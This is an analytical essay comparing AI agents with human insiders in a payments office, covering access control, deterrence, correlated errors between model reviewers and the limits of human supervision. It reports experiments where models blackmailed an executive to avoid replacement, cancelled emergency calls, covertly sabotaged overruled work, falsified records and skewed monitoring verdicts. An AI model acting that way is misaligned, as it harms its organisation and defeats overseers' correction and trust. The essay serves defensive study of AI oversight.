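Martin and Mercer compare human and AI insiders on several traits, of which intention is the hardest to apply to AI. A person acts intentionally if he knows his actions are illicit and harmful. For a language model, they equate intention with the system's design or instructions, but allow that it might also emerge without either. They warn that what looks like calculated deceit may be a by-product of statistical prediction.

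*A Survey of Agentic AI and Cybersecurity* (2026) attributes the insider risk from agents to their autonomy, and contrasts this with human insider risk, which depends on motivation and limited attention. The difference matters more for measures that look for signs of disloyalty, which require a theory of the agent's motives, than for measures that limit what the agent can do, which do not.

Outsiders can influence both employees and AI agents. A spy's handler may use money, threats or flattery on an employee, and an attacker may use prompt injection on an agent. Martin and Mercer report that flattery and politeness affect language models too, and that training a model to follow instructions tends to make it easier to manipulate. These vulnerabilities have different causes in people and models, so teaching staff to recognise a con man has no direct equivalent for an agent.

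Insider-risk thinking about timing applies better to AI agents. A model may arrive with a hidden flaw, for example because someone tampered with its training data, or it may change later because of new data, an update or a long series of small edits to its instructions. The insider-risk office should therefore vet the agent again after each change. Unlike with people, the office can often keep a tested version of a model and its instructions fixed for months.

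Access control is the part of an insider-risk programme that carries over best to AI agents. Employees collect permissions as they change jobs because nobody cancels the old ones. An agent often starts with far more access than a clerk, since organisations buy agents to process large volumes of data. Martin and Mercer add that an agent might persuade a manager to widen its access by claiming that it cannot do its work otherwise. The remedy for both employees and agents is to grant only the access a task needs and review it regularly.

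One prediction is that AI insiders will be more covert than human ones, because AI works faster and may have learned from every published insider case. This seems too pessimistic for an agent that can act only through tools the organisation controls. Software can record each use of those tools, whereas a clerk can memorise an account number without leaving a record. The prediction is more plausible when the agent can write and run its own programs, because these could open channels that nobody is monitoring.

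The last trait is accountability. A court can punish a clerk, but nobody has settled whether an AI system can be meaningfully accountable, or who should be accountable in its place.

The table compares common measures with their nearest equivalents for an agent. Most of the equivalents come from Martin and Mercer, but the judgements in the last column do not.

| Measure for people | Nearest equivalent for an agent | Does it transfer? |
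|---|---|---|
| CV and references | Model card, a document about a model's purpose and test results | Partly; the developer usually writes it |
| Criminal record check | A public register of misbehaviour by AI systems | Not until somebody keeps one |
| Psychological assessment | Tests of honesty and resistance to manipulation | Partly; the model may behave differently at work |
| Review of access rights | The same review | Yes |
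| Monitoring of computer use | Logs and alarms on the agent's actions | Yes, if someone can check the alarms |
| Reports by colleagues | Reports by staff, or by models from other vendors | Partly; a model that monitors can also fail |
| Threat of dismissal or prosecution | None for the agent itself | Hardly |

A programme that treats AI agents and staff separately will miss cases where they work together. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) describes a comparison between British guidance on human insiders and a safety case, which is a structured argument that a system is safe enough. Researchers had prepared the safety case for an exercise about a company called RobotCorp. It covered sabotage by AI but left out the possibility that an AI system might manipulate employees, teach a malicious employee new skills, or help an outsider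 get in.

### Insider, outsider or tool

Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deceptive behaviour, and the AI Policy Network want the American government to treat AI models as insiders. Their memorandum, *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk* (Pistillo, Stix and colleagues, 2026), argues that a model with privileged access and the ability to act against its organisation's wishes poses a risk "functionally indistinguishable" from that of a human insider. It reports that AI models now run on classified military networks. Most American rules on insider risk refer to "a person" or "personnel", so existing programmes may not cover these models.

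The assumption that every insider is a person was reasonable when only people did work that required judgement about secret material. It is "no longer valid" where agents do such work. The memorandum also notes that official definitions include harm an insider causes "unwittingly", so an agency could extend its rules to models without first deciding whether a model can have intentions.

The harm from a leaked file may be "functionally indistinguishable" whether a person or an AI agent leaks it, but measures that work on people may not work on AI agents. Pistillo and colleagues themselves recommend testing models under hostile conditions, monitoring them continuously and adding controls that hold even if testing and monitoring fail. None of these measures relies on a model fearing punishment. They acknowledge that a model that misbehaves in such tests will not necessarily misbehave in real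 use.

They are less convincing when they say that the government has dealt "successfully" with human insiders, since they also mention some who hid their actions for decades. Extending a human programme to agents also extends its weaknesses, and *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) notes that even leading AI developers have acknowledged they cannot yet defend themselves against sophisticated insiders, such as employees working with a foreign intelligence service.

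Buck Shlegeris, who studies how to use AI systems safely even if they try to cause harm, thinks AI agents combine the security difficulties of outsiders and insiders. In *Comparing risk from internally-deployed AI to insider and outsider threats from humans*, he writes that companies control outsiders mostly with fixed, automatic rules. For instance, nothing a Facebook user types into a post should reveal another user's private messages. Engineers inside the company need much wider access, so the company relies on their colleagues to review their code and approve sensitive commands. This is practical because there are fewer engineers than users and an engineer caught attacking the system seldom gets a second try.

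Shlegeris expects AI agents that do engineering work to need an insider's wide access and to be as numerous as outsiders. Fixed rules would then be too restrictive for the work, and there would be too few people to review everything the agents do. He says he is unsure whether the agents will need wide access, which is the most important point. They will not need it if a company can divide the work into narrow tasks.

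Several people with experience of corporate IT who replied to him think that it can. One wrote that AI is a tool, like a script, and that calling it an insider misunderstands how IT departments already handle internal risk. Another pointed out that human developers would also work faster with full access to every system, but most companies do not give it to them. Vincent, chief technology officer of Outerlimit, a vendor with a commercial interest in the answer, argues that agents lack the concern for careers, colleagues and reputations that much of security relies on. He would therefore limit both what an agent can do and what it can possess. For example, if an office approves each purchase but lets the agent hold the card number, the agent can still pass the number on.

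The tool view fits the payments office well, because ordinary software can restrict its agent to a few actions. It fits an agent that maintains a company's software less well, because the company cannot easily list in advance all the changes it will need. Even in the payments office, confinement solves only part of the insider problem, because the agent can still approve the wrong transfers.

### Blackmail at a fictional company

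In June 2025 Anthropic published an experiment on what it called agentic misalignment. It put 16 models from several developers into invented workplaces to see whether they would act like malicious insiders. In the main scenario, as Willison describes it in *Agentic Misalignment*, the model handles a company's email. It learns from the emails that the company is about to replace it and that the person responsible is having an affair. The model can accept the replacement or threaten to reveal the affair.

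Claude Opus 4 attempted blackmail in 96 of 100 runs, Gemini 2.5 Pro in 95, GPT-4.1 and Grok 3 Beta in 80 each, and DeepSeek-R1 in 79. Nolan (2025), in *Leading AI models show up to 96% blackmail rate*, calls DeepSeek-R1's rate the lowest, but it does not seem to be the lowest among all 16 models. iAfrica reports rates of 12 per cent for Llama 4 Maverick, 9 per cent for OpenAI's o3 and 1 per cent for its o4-mini in adapted versions of the test. Both o3 and o4-mini had misunderstood the original version.

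In another scenario, an executive was trapped in a server room with too little oxygen, and the model could cancel the call to the emergency services. Most of the models tested cancelled it at least some of the time. Anthropic called this scenario "extremely contrived".

The researchers acknowledged that they had deliberately closed off other ways for the models to achieve their goals, while real workplaces usually offer more choices. They had also placed the important facts close together, which may have suggested to the model that it should use them. At the time, they knew of no case of this behaviour in real use.

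Claude Opus 4 blackmailed far more often when it wrote in its reasoning that the scenario was real than when it wrote that the scenario was a test. This makes it harder to dismiss the results as play-acting, although a model's written reasoning does not reliably show why it acts.

Without a human comparison group, the rates cannot show whether an agent is more likely than a clerk to resort to blackmail when someone threatens its position. They do show that in 2025 a model could pass its developer's safety training and still resort to blackmail under pressure.

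### Better scores and new failures

Newer models do much better on the blackmail scenario. According to Anthropic's *Teaching Claude why*, every Claude model since Haiku 4.5 has had a perfect score. *Narration-of-Thought* (2026) tested models from several vendors on the same scenario and one about corporate espionage, and none carried out the harmful action. Some answers to the blackmail scenario were cut off, but they were heading towards a refusal. The paper recommends harder and less widely known scenarios, since a good score on a famous test may be weak evidence of how a model will do on other tests.

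*Teaching Claude Why* (Kutasov, Jermyn and colleagues, 2026) shows how a good test score can mislead, much as coaching might help a spy pass a polygraph. The researchers trained Claude Sonnet 4 on about 10,000 examples in which an assistant declined to misbehave in situations like those in the test. Misbehaviour on three such tests fell only from 22 to 15 per cent, but it fell to about 3 per cent when the examples also gave good ethical reasons for declining. Training on these look-alike situations did not improve behaviour on broader, held-back tests, and the researchers warn that it can hide a problem without doing much to solve it.

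A different set of examples, in which a user faced the ethical dilemma and the model gave advice, worked equally well with about 1/28 as much text. The resulting model also did better on a broader assessment, so it had probably learned something more general than how to pass one test.

The same work reports that most of the safety training for Claude 4 consisted of ordinary conversations in which the model used no tools. Kutasov and colleagues think that in an unfamiliar situation the model fell back on its earlier training and continued the prompt as a dramatic story about an AI. Misbehaviour was more common when the AI in the scenario had a name other than Claude. The suggested cause has little to do with grievance or ambition, so a security officer looking for signs of resentment would have missed it.

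Some of the original researchers later tested newer models in other invented workplaces (Lynch, Hughes and colleagues, *Agentic Misalignment in Summer 2026*, 2026). One was an AI laboratory whose managers had overruled the model's objections to an experiment. Gemini 3.1 Pro secretly sabotaged the work in 11 of 20 runs, and in one of 20 runs Kimi K2.6 made an unauthorised change and did not disclose it. Ten other models did nothing covert in 200 runs, although most sometimes changed or stopped the work without permission but told the team.

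A model with no covert sabotage in 20 runs could still have a true rate of up to about 14 per cent, at 95 per cent confidence. The researchers had also searched for scenarios that produced failures and tuned this one mainly against two of the models, so the results do not rank the models fairly. Gemini 3.1 Pro wrote that it might be in a test in 12 of its 20 runs, but it sabotaged the work at about the same rate in the other eight.

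In another scenario, the founder of a failing company asked the agent to tidy up records that showed a suspicious payment of $35,000 to himself. DeepSeek V4 altered company records in all 20 runs and GPT-5.5 in 13, while Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 3.5 Flash never did. The agents that altered records were doing what a dishonest person asked. For the payments office, this may be a more urgent worry than an agent with a scheme of its own, because a dishonest clerk no longer needs a human accomplice.

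Lynch and colleagues also found that when a model is used as a monitor, what it is told about the use of its verdict can change that verdict. They asked models to judge whether another model had obeyed its instructions in cases where it had refused on ethical grounds. Claude Mythos Preview answered wrongly 85.6 per cent of the time when told that an honest answer would help train future models not to refuse, and 16.7 per cent of the time when told that the opposite answer would have that effect. A stricter definition of obedience cut the first figure to 6.7 per cent, mostly because the model then declined to answer. An office that uses a model to monitor its agent should therefore give the monitor precise rules and no unnecessary information about how its verdict will be used.

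*A Systematic Survey of Security Threats and Defenses in LLM-Based AI Agents* (2026) calls the analogy with human insiders "precise" and argues that no test before deployment can detect an AI insider. This is true only because the survey defines an AI insider as an agent that behaves well in every test and badly afterwards. The experiments above found misbehaviour before deployment, so tests catch some harmful agents, but an office cannot assume that they catch all of them. The 2025 remark about the lack of real cases is out of date, because OpenAI's agents broke into the systems of Hugging Face, another AI company, in July 2026.

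### Dismissing a clerk and withdrawing a model

Punishment protects an office by deterring theft and removing thieves. In the simplest account of deterrence, a clerk stays honest if the chance of detection, multiplied by what he would lose, exceeds what he would gain. Suppose a fraudster offers him $20,000. The clerk puts the chance of detection at 10 per cent, and losing his job and perhaps his liberty would be as bad for him as losing $400,000. His expected loss is $40,000, so he refuses.

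Deterrence depends on the chance of detection that the clerk believes in. The National Research Council thought that polygraph screening might deter some people even at a setting that catches few spies, if they believed in the test. It based this on field reports and indirect evidence, not on measured rates of spying. Fear of punishment plausibly keeps staff honest, but how well it works is "not established".

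It is not obvious what punishment would deter an agent. It has no salary, family or reputation to lose, and it may not remember a reprimand after a task ends. An office could write a threat into the agent's instructions, and this might change its behaviour, as flattery can, but an attacker can also add text. The blackmail experiment is another reason for caution, because its models misbehaved after learning that the company was about to replace them. The replacement was not a punishment, so the experiment did not test deterrence, but it does not support the idea that threatening to replace an agent makes it safer.

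Martin and Mercer suggest deterring outsiders instead, by persuading them that any attempt to plant or manipulate an AI insider will fail and become public. This could work on a supplier with a business to lose, but it would do less to deter an anonymous forger abroad.

An office can still remove a misbehaving agent. A commenter on Shlegeris's post compared a team of 100 developers with 100 agents running on one model. The company can dismiss a developer who keeps releasing dangerous code and lose about 1 per cent of its team, but if one agent does the same, any remedy applied to the model affects all 100.

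Withdrawing a model that runs 100 agents can be as reasonable as dismissing one developer from a team of 100. If a flaw in the model caused the incident, the other 99 agents have it too, so withdrawal loses 100 times as much work but also prevents roughly 100 times as much harm. A repair to the model likewise reaches every copy, whereas dismissing one developer doesn't change the habits of the other 99. But withdrawal stops all the work at once and leaves no colleagues to cover for the missing agents, so a manager will be tempted to call the incident an exception and carry on.

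Leaving an agent in service after its bad transfers are blocked can let many frauds through, even when monitoring works fairly well. Suppose an alarm has an 80 per cent chance of stopping each fraudulent transfer, independently of the others. If the office dismisses a dishonest clerk the first time the alarm catches him, he completes an average of (1 − 0.8)/0.8 = 0.25 fraudulent transfers. If the office blocks an agent's bad transfers but keeps it in service, 1,000 attempts will produce about 200 successful frauds. The alarm is equally effective in both cases, but most of the protection against the clerk comes from dismissing him.

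The assumption that an office can remove a harmful worker and carry on almost as before no longer holds if one model does most of the work. The office could restore that ability by keeping a second, tested model from another vendor, or enough trained clerks to handle urgent payments. The payment software could then stop the agent from approving transfers after the first confirmed fraud, and allow it only to read invoices until someone finds the cause.

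## Two-person checks and the assumption of independent judgement

An office with a second model in reserve might have both models approve every transfer, as two clerks once did. Whether this makes fraud harder depends on how often both models miss the same forgery.

### The arithmetic of a second reviewer

Suppose that each of two reviewers misses a share p of forged invoices. If their misses are unrelated, the chance that both miss the same forgery is p × p. When misses tend to coincide, statisticians measure the tendency with a correlation, ρ. It is 0 if the misses are unrelated and 1 if both reviewers always miss the same forgeries. For two reviewers with the same miss rate, the definition is

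ρ = (P(both miss) − p²) / (p(1 − p))

which rearranges to

P(both miss) = p² + ρp(1 − p)

If each reviewer misses 10 per cent of forgeries, and ρ is the correlation between their misses, then both miss 1 per cent of forgeries at ρ = 0, 6.4 per cent at ρ = 0.6 and 10 per cent at ρ = 1. At ρ = 0.6, the second reviewer misses 64 per cent of the forgeries that the first has missed, compared with 10 per cent of all forgeries.

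Small correlations matter more when the reviewers are good. If each reviewer misses 1 per cent of forgeries, two independent reviewers would both miss one in 10,000. With ρ at 0.1, they would both miss about 11 in 10,000.

Two reviewers' misses can be highly correlated even when the reviewers work separately and never copy each other. Suppose that 90 of every 100 forgeries are crude and each reviewer misses 2 per cent of them, while the other ten are excellent and each reviewer misses 82 per cent of those. Each reviewer then misses 10 per cent of forgeries overall. If they judge every invoice separately, about 6.8 per cent of forgeries get past both, nearly all of them excellent ones, and ρ is 0.64.

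### Twenty-seven programs for one problem

Software engineers once relied on a similar assumption about programmers. In N-version programming, several people write the same program separately, a computer runs all the versions, and the system uses the majority's output. If the versions fail independently, even fairly unreliable ones can form a very reliable system. By the mid-1980s, the Airbus A310 was using two separately written programs to control its slats and flaps.

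Knight and Leveson reported a test of the assumption in *An Experimental Evaluation of the Assumption of Independence in Multi-Version Programming* (1986). Students at two American universities wrote 27 programs from one specification for a simple anti-missile system, which had to decide from radar data whether to launch an interceptor. Each program had to pass 200 random tests. The researchers then ran all 27 on a million random inputs and compared the results with those of another program they had good reason to trust.

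The programs were individually very reliable. Six never failed, and the worst failed on less than 1 per cent of inputs. If they had failed independently at these rates, two or more would have failed together on about 126 inputs, but this happened on 1,255. On two inputs, eight programs failed at once. In the most striking case, a program from Virginia failed 323 times, and a program from California failed on all of the same inputs. Independent failures would have given that pair less than one expected shared failure, and their correlation was about 0.59. Many other pairs never failed together.

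The students made similar mathematical mistakes. Four compared the cosines of angles instead of the angles themselves, which is equivalent in theory but not when a computer rounds its numbers. Three points lie on a straight line when the angle they form is either 0 or 180 degrees, and more than one student overlooked one of these cases.

Algirdas Avizienis, a pioneer of N-version programming, and several of his former students criticized the experiment. They said that the programs were small, the testing was inadequate and the "classroom programmers" had followed a casual process. In their own experiment at UCLA, which they considered more rigorous, programmers removed 82 faults before the programs were accepted, and only one pair of these faults was identical.

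Knight and Leveson, in *A Reply to the Criticisms of the Knight & Leveson Experiment*, answered that the UCLA experiment had not tested independence, because it counted identical faults and two different faults can make two programs fail on the same input. They also cited a NASA experiment in which one of their critics had taken part. It used 20 programs, developed by a method closely related to UCLA's, and again found that failures were not independent. The reply gives only one side of the dispute, but Knight and Leveson are right that nobody can establish independence without counting joint failures.

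Majority voting did reduce failures in Knight and Leveson's experiment. An average version failed about 700 times per million inputs, and an average group of three, deciding by majority, failed about 40 times. If failures had been independent, the groups would have failed only about once. The experiment covered only one small problem, but one counterexample is enough to refute a general rule, so the assumption that people who work separately will fail independently was "never valid".

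### Fraud with an accomplice

Two approvers can also collude to defeat the control. *Occupational Fraud 2026* (2026), a report by the Association of Certified Fraud Examiners (ACFE), covers 2,402 frauds that ACFE members investigated between January 2024 and September 2025.

| People involved | Share of cases | Median loss |
|---|---|---|
| One | 51% | $55,000 |
| Two | 18% | $125,000 |
| Three or more | 31% | $324,000 |

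These figures fit poorly with the Missouri guideline's claim that collusion is much less likely than misconduct by one person. However, they do not measure how likely two clerks are to conspire, because they include only frauds that somebody discovered and investigated, and an accomplice may be a supplier or customer with no power to approve anything. Where a two-person rule works, it also stops many lone thieves, which raises the share of successful frauds that involve accomplices. ACFE suggests that losses are higher when people collude partly because several people can bypass controls together. People may also recruit accomplices when there is more to steal.

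A dishonest supplier trying to bribe their way past two honest clerks had to corrupt both. If the office replaces both clerks with copies of one model, a single hidden instruction may work on both copies. It is then no longer valid to assume that an outsider must win over each approver separately.

### When two models are wrong together

Whether models from different companies avoid this problem depends on how much their errors overlap. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) measured this overlap across hundreds of models. The study used the answers of 349 models to 12,032 multiple-choice questions on a HuggingFace leaderboard, and of 71 models to 14,042 questions on Stanford's Helm leaderboard. It also had 20 models rate 1,800 pairings of a résumé with a job.

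When two models both answered a Helm question wrongly, they chose the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time on average. Random choice among the wrong answers would give 33 per cent. On HuggingFace, where most questions have more options, the share was 42 per cent, against about 13 per cent for random choice.

On Helm, accuracy affected agreement more than having the same maker did. The regression predicts 60 per cent agreement for two models of average accuracy from different companies, and about 74 per cent if both are one standard deviation more accurate. Having the same maker adds about 2 percentage points. On HuggingFace, a shared maker adds 7 points, a shared basic architecture adds 8, and raising both models' accuracy by one standard deviation adds 5. So an office that picks the best model from each of two vendors may get two that make the same mistakes.

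The 60 per cent share measures how often two models give the same wrong answer when both are wrong, whereas ρ depends on how often both are wrong, so putting the share into the formula as ρ would be an error. For example, if reviewers can only approve or hold, two who both misjudge a forgery must both have approved it. The share would then be 100 per cent, even if their misses were independent.

Kohli (2026), in *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes*, measured the correlation that the formula needs. Nine models from seven families judged whether one sentence follows from another, contradicts it or does neither. For each of 1,000 items in the main test, the correct answer was the majority view of 100 people. The average correlation between two models' errors was 0.39. The effective number of independent judges in a panel of k is

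k / (1 + (k − 1)ρ)

so nine models were worth about 2.2. When all nine agreed, they were still wrong 9 per cent of the time. Changing the wording of the instructions made almost no difference, and asking the models to reason step by step raised the correlation to 0.46.

The table puts these correlations into the formula for two reviewers who each miss 10 per cent of forgeries. The last column is only an illustration, because the models in the experiment made errors on about a third of the items and nobody has shown that the correlations would be the same for invoices.

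| Pair of reviewers | ρ | Both miss |
|---|---|---|
| Fully independent | 0 | 1% |
| Two people, from Kohli's estimate | 0.08 | 1.7% |
| Two models from different families, on average | 0.39 | 4.5% |
| Two models from the same family | 0.44 | 4.9% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.5 and Gemini 2.5 Pro | 0.60 | 6.4% |
| Two reviewers that always err together | 1 | 10% |

The figure for people is probably too favourable. Kohli sampled labels from the pooled answers of all 100 people, a method that cannot detect whether two particular people share a misconception. The same pool also determined what counted as correct.

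Other studies from 2026 also find that models share errors, but they differ on how many. In *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026), the average correlation between different models was 0.24, and ten judges were worth about 3.5 independent ones. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) reports correlations of 0.74 to 0.82 between the forecasts of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini, and cites 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. Those figures concern the size and direction of forecast errors, so they should not be used in the formula either.

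*N-Version Programming with Coding Agents* (Ron, Baudry and Monperrus, 2026) reports a follow-up to the 1986 experiment in which AI coding agents worked from the original specification, using 23 models and three programming languages. Of the 69 attempts, 48 produced programs that passed the 200 entry tests. On a million inputs, two or more programs failed together 429 times, compared with about 115 expected if the programs failed independently. Many had made the same mistake, drawing a circle through three points when the specification called for the smallest circle that contains them. Of the pairs of programs that came from different agents and both failed at least once, more than half failed on exactly the same inputs.

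Ron and colleagues still consider voting useful because it cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. However, one very bad program caused more than half of all the failures, and any two better programs can outvote it. Without that program, the average would have been about 173 before any voting. Voting therefore helped much less with the common fault than with this unusual one.

### Does a model favour its own work?

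If one model does the work and a copy checks it, the copy might also be too lenient. The evidence that models favour their own output is mixed. *Quantifying and Mitigating Self-Preference Bias of LLM Judges* (2026) tested 20 models and found that eight favoured their own output, nine marked it down and three did neither to a measurable degree. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) repeated four well-known studies and attributed about 90 per cent of the bias they had measured to judges' uncertainty, but some bias remained.

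Double approval depends on whether a model accepts its own mistakes, which is a narrower question than whether it favours its own writing. *Verification Mirage* (2026) tested this by having models judge wrong answers to questions about medical images, without telling them which model had produced each answer. Every model was more likely to accept its own errors than those of other models, even after the researchers adjusted for how lenient each judge was and how readily judges accepted each model's errors.

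An office should therefore avoid having a model check its own reasoning. It could also show the second reviewer the invoice but not the first reviewer's explanation, since a persuasive explanation of a wrong decision might mislead any reviewer.

### Another vendor, a person or a fixed rule

Using a second vendor's model is better than running two identical copies, but it may be only slightly better than using another model from the same family. In Kohli's main test, switching from the same family to a second vendor would reduce joint misses only from 4.9 to 4.5 per cent, and the three most closely correlated pairs all came from different vendors. Models with different brand names may also share an origin. Kim and colleagues found that a Google model and one from the company Writer gave the same wrong answer in 99.9 per cent of the cases where both erred, although neither company had announced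 any connection.

The quality of the second model may matter more than its maker. *When Does a Second Model Help?* (2026) planted errors in work for models to review and scored each arrangement on the errors it found and the false alarms it raised. A model reviewing its own work scored 27 per cent. The best reviewer that was a different model scored 32 per cent, but a weaker one scored only 24 per cent. The paper does not treat these differences as firmly established.

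A different type of model may help more. In *Replicability, Reproducibility, and Robustness in Political and Social Science Research* (2026), large language models tended to misclassify the same documents. RoBERTa, an older and smaller language model, shared fewer of their errors, though its errors still overlapped with theirs by about a quarter.

A person and a model probably differ more than two models do. A clerk ignores hidden instructions that might steer a model, and a model does not get tired and swap digits. This is a good reason to prefer a mixed pair, but it is not a measurement. Kohli leaves open whether mixed panels would solve the problem. The advantage also shrinks if the clerk relies on the agent. If she passes half of what the agent approves without looking and judges the rest independently, and each of them misses 10 per cent of the forgeries they examine, the pair misses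 5.5 per cent. The share she does not check has the same effect in the formula as ρ.

Ordinary code is the most promising check to pair with a model when the task can be reduced to a rule. A program that compares the account number on an invoice with the supplier's record is unaffected by how convincing a forgery looks. Suppose that 70 per cent of forgeries change the account number and the program stops all of them. If two models with ρ = 0.39 both miss 4.5 per cent of the rest, the share of all forgeries that gets through falls to about 1.4 per cent. The program will not catch an invoice for goods that never arrived unless somebody adds a rule that compares invoices with delivery records.

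The rule must also be correct, but a model that misunderstands a task may repeat the misunderstanding in the code that checks its work. In *Validating Autoformalized Specifications via Contrapuntal Languages* (2026), models stated what a program should do in two formal languages, so that a mismatch would reveal errors. When both statements were wrong, they were wrong in the same way 21.9 per cent of the time on one set of tasks, compared with 25.2 per cent when both were in the same language. On another set, using two languages reduced the share from 10.1 to 5.7 per cent. Some errors were still shared, so someone who understands payments should still write or check the rules.

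### Counting two reviewers as two

When the office plants forgeries to test its reviewers, it should record how many each one misses and how many both miss. If the share that both miss is close to the product of their individual miss rates, the office can count them as two independent checks. It should run the test under normal working conditions, so if the clerk usually sees the agent's verdict before she decides, she should see it in the test too.

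Suppose the office plants 1,000 forgeries and each reviewer misses 100. If their misses are independent, about ten forgeries should get past both reviewers, compared with about 45 if the correlation (ρ) is 0.39, so the test would easily distinguish between the two. If the office found ten joint misses, it could be 95 per cent confident that the true rate of joint misses was below about 1.7 per cent, and therefore that ρ was below about 0.08.

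Kohli proposes treating a panel's results with caution if its effective size is less than half its actual size. This rule is sensible for nine judges, but it can never apply to a pair with positively correlated errors, because even two identical reviewers have an effective size of one, exactly half their number.

A test with only crude forgeries would miss the excellent ones that both reviewers accept, so a tester who plays the adaptive attacker should make some of the forgeries. The office should also repeat the test when either model changes.

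Testing becomes impractical when the required failure rate is extremely low. If each reviewer missed one forgery in 10,000 and their errors were independent, both would miss the same forgery once in 100 million. By the rule of three, confirming that rate would take 300 million planted forgeries without a joint miss. Butler and Finelli argue for similar reasons, in *The Infeasibility of Experimental Quantification of Life-Critical Software Reliability*, that experiments cannot justify assuming independence in software that must almost never fail.

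A payments office rarely needs such extreme reliability, so it can usually measure how often the agent and the clerk both miss the same problem and decide whether that rate is low enough. Until it does, their independence remains "not established", and the office should plan as if it had only one reviewer.

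## Human supervision: drivers, operators and approval prompts

If the clerk and the agent cannot count as two reviewers, the payments office might have the agent handle every transfer while the clerk watches and steps in when something looks wrong. This assumes that a person watching an automated system will notice a fault and stop it in time.

She would have to notice the fault, work out what was wrong, and act before the money left. If she managed each step nine times in ten, given that she had managed the one before, she would stop about 73 per cent of faults (0.9 × 0.9 × 0.9). Long before people supervised AI, psychologists had reason to doubt that people would reliably notice faults.

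### Radar operators and a blank clock

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force wanted to know how long radar operators could search a screen before they began to miss submarines. Norman Mackworth, a psychologist at Cambridge, designed a simpler task to test this. A pointer moved round a blank clock face in equal jumps, one a second. Occasionally it jumped twice the usual distance, and the observer had to press a key. Over a two-hour watch, observers missed about one in six double jumps in the first half-hour and about one in four after that.

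Bainbridge (1983), in *Ironies of Automation*, cites Mackworth for the claim that even a highly motivated person cannot watch a display for more than about half an hour if very little happens on it. She calls monitoring for unlikely faults "humanly impossible". Mackworth's figures don't support a claim that strong, since his observers still caught most of the double jumps they were watching for. But their task was easier than supervising a good automated system, because they knew a double jump would come every few minutes, while an operator may wait months for a fault.

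People detect fewer failures in automated systems that seldom fail, so a more reliable machine tends to have a less watchful supervisor. The US National Transportation Safety Board's crash report *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019) reviews research on this "automation complacency", which means inadequate monitoring of an automated system. Researchers have found it in simulated factories, air traffic control and aircraft accidents. It also occurs at sea, as when the cruise ship *Royal Majesty* ran aground off Nantucket in 1995, about 17 miles off course. The cable to its satellite antenna had come loose more than a day earlier, and the crew had kept trusting the position on the display.

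Automation bias is the related habit of accepting a machine's output without checking it. The clerk would show this bias if she accepted the agent's assessment of an invoice without looking at the invoice, whereas she would be complacent if she stopped watching the agent.

### The work that automation leaves behind

Bainbridge, a psychologist at University College London, wrote about chemical plants and similar processes. She observed that designers who think operators are unreliable automate whatever they can and leave the rest to the operators. The remaining work is usually monitoring the automatic system and taking over when it fails.

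Taking over is harder for someone who has only been watching. Skills fade without practice, so an experienced operator may become an inexperienced one after years of monitoring, and handling a fault is likely to take more skill than normal running. The operator would also lack a sense of what the plant was doing. Operators who ran plants by hand sometimes arrived 15 to 30 minutes before their shift to get that sense.

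When a company installs a computer because it makes better decisions than people do, the operator monitoring it cannot check those decisions as the computer makes them, and can only judge whether they look acceptable. The payments office would face this problem if it bought an agent to spot forgeries that clerks miss, then asked a clerk to confirm that the agent had spotted them.

Bainbridge considered several remedies and found problems with most of them. An alarm can alert the operator, but someone has to notice when the alarm stops working. A company can make operators keep a log, but people can write down numbers without noticing what they are. It can create artificial faults to keep operators alert, but if the computer seems to fail often, they will stop trusting it. The same objection applies to the forgeries the office might plant to test its clerk. The office could reduce the problem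 by telling her, right after she judges a planted forgery, that it was a test, as some airport X-ray machines do after showing screeners a fake image of a weapon.

Her firmest advice is that a process that can go wrong within seconds needs a reliable automatic response. If engineers can't provide one and the consequences of failure are unacceptable, they should not build the process. The paper shows that engineers in 1983 already had good reasons not to rely on a person to catch a rare, fast fault. Because it is an essay that draws on other people's studies, it does not show how often supervisors fail.

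### How a car-safety standard gives credit to the driver

ISO 26262 is the international standard for the safety of electrical and electronic systems in road vehicles. Engineers using it rate each hazard from a malfunction by how badly it could injure people, how often the car is in a situation where the malfunction could cause harm, and how many drivers or other road users could avoid that harm. The last rating is called controllability.

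The ratings together determine how rigorously engineers must develop the system, on a scale from A to D. For a fault that could kill someone in an everyday driving situation, controllability affects the result as follows:

| Controllability class | Share of people who can usually avoid the harm | Required level |
|---|---|---|
| C1 | At least 99% | B |
| C2 | At least 90% | C |
| C3 | Less than 90% | D, the strictest |

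Assuming that the driver can control a fault lets engineers work to a less demanding safety level. This is reasonable when the driver is already steering, because she will feel the car pull to one side and correct it. To demonstrate 99 per cent controllability by experiment, engineers would need to test about 300 drivers without any failing to cope, according to the rule of three.

The result would apply only to people like those drivers. Someone who has watched the car steer itself for 20 minutes may have her hands off the wheel and not be paying attention. If engineers add automated steering to the car and keep the old rating, they repeat the mistake of the Ariane engineers, who relied on the record of a different rocket. The assumption that 99 per cent of drivers can handle the fault is "no longer valid" if many people who are only supervising cannot, even if it was true of people who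 were driving.

### Six seconds in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, an Uber test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with an experimental automated driving system and employed an operator to sit behind the wheel, watch the road and take over in an emergency. The National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB) reconstructed the last six seconds before the impact from the system's data and from a camera that faced the operator.

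| Seconds before impact | Driving system | Operator |
|---|---|---|
| About 6 | Drives at about 44 mph | Looks down towards her phone |
| 5.6 | Detects the woman and classifies her as a vehicle | Looking down |
| 5.2 to 2.5 | Changes the classification repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle | Looking down |
| 1.5 | Locates an object partly in the car's lane and plans a path around it | Looking down |
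| 1.2 | Calculates that a collision is imminent and suppresses braking for one second | Looks up about 1 second before impact |
| 0.2 | Sounds an alarm and plans a gradual slowdown | Looking at the road |
| 0.02 | Disengages when the operator takes the wheel | Begins to steer |

The car was travelling at 39 mph when it hit her. The system had tracked her throughout but never predicted her path correctly. Each time it changed her classification, it discarded the record of her earlier positions, so it could not calculate that she was crossing. Its designers had also not planned for pedestrians who cross away from a crosswalk.

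Uber had added the one-second delay because it feared that false alarms would cause violent braking. The delay was also meant to give the operator time to take over, but no alarm sounded when the delay began. When it ended, the system was designed to brake hard only if that would prevent the collision, not if it would merely make it less severe. In practice, the design depended on the operator noticing the danger herself.

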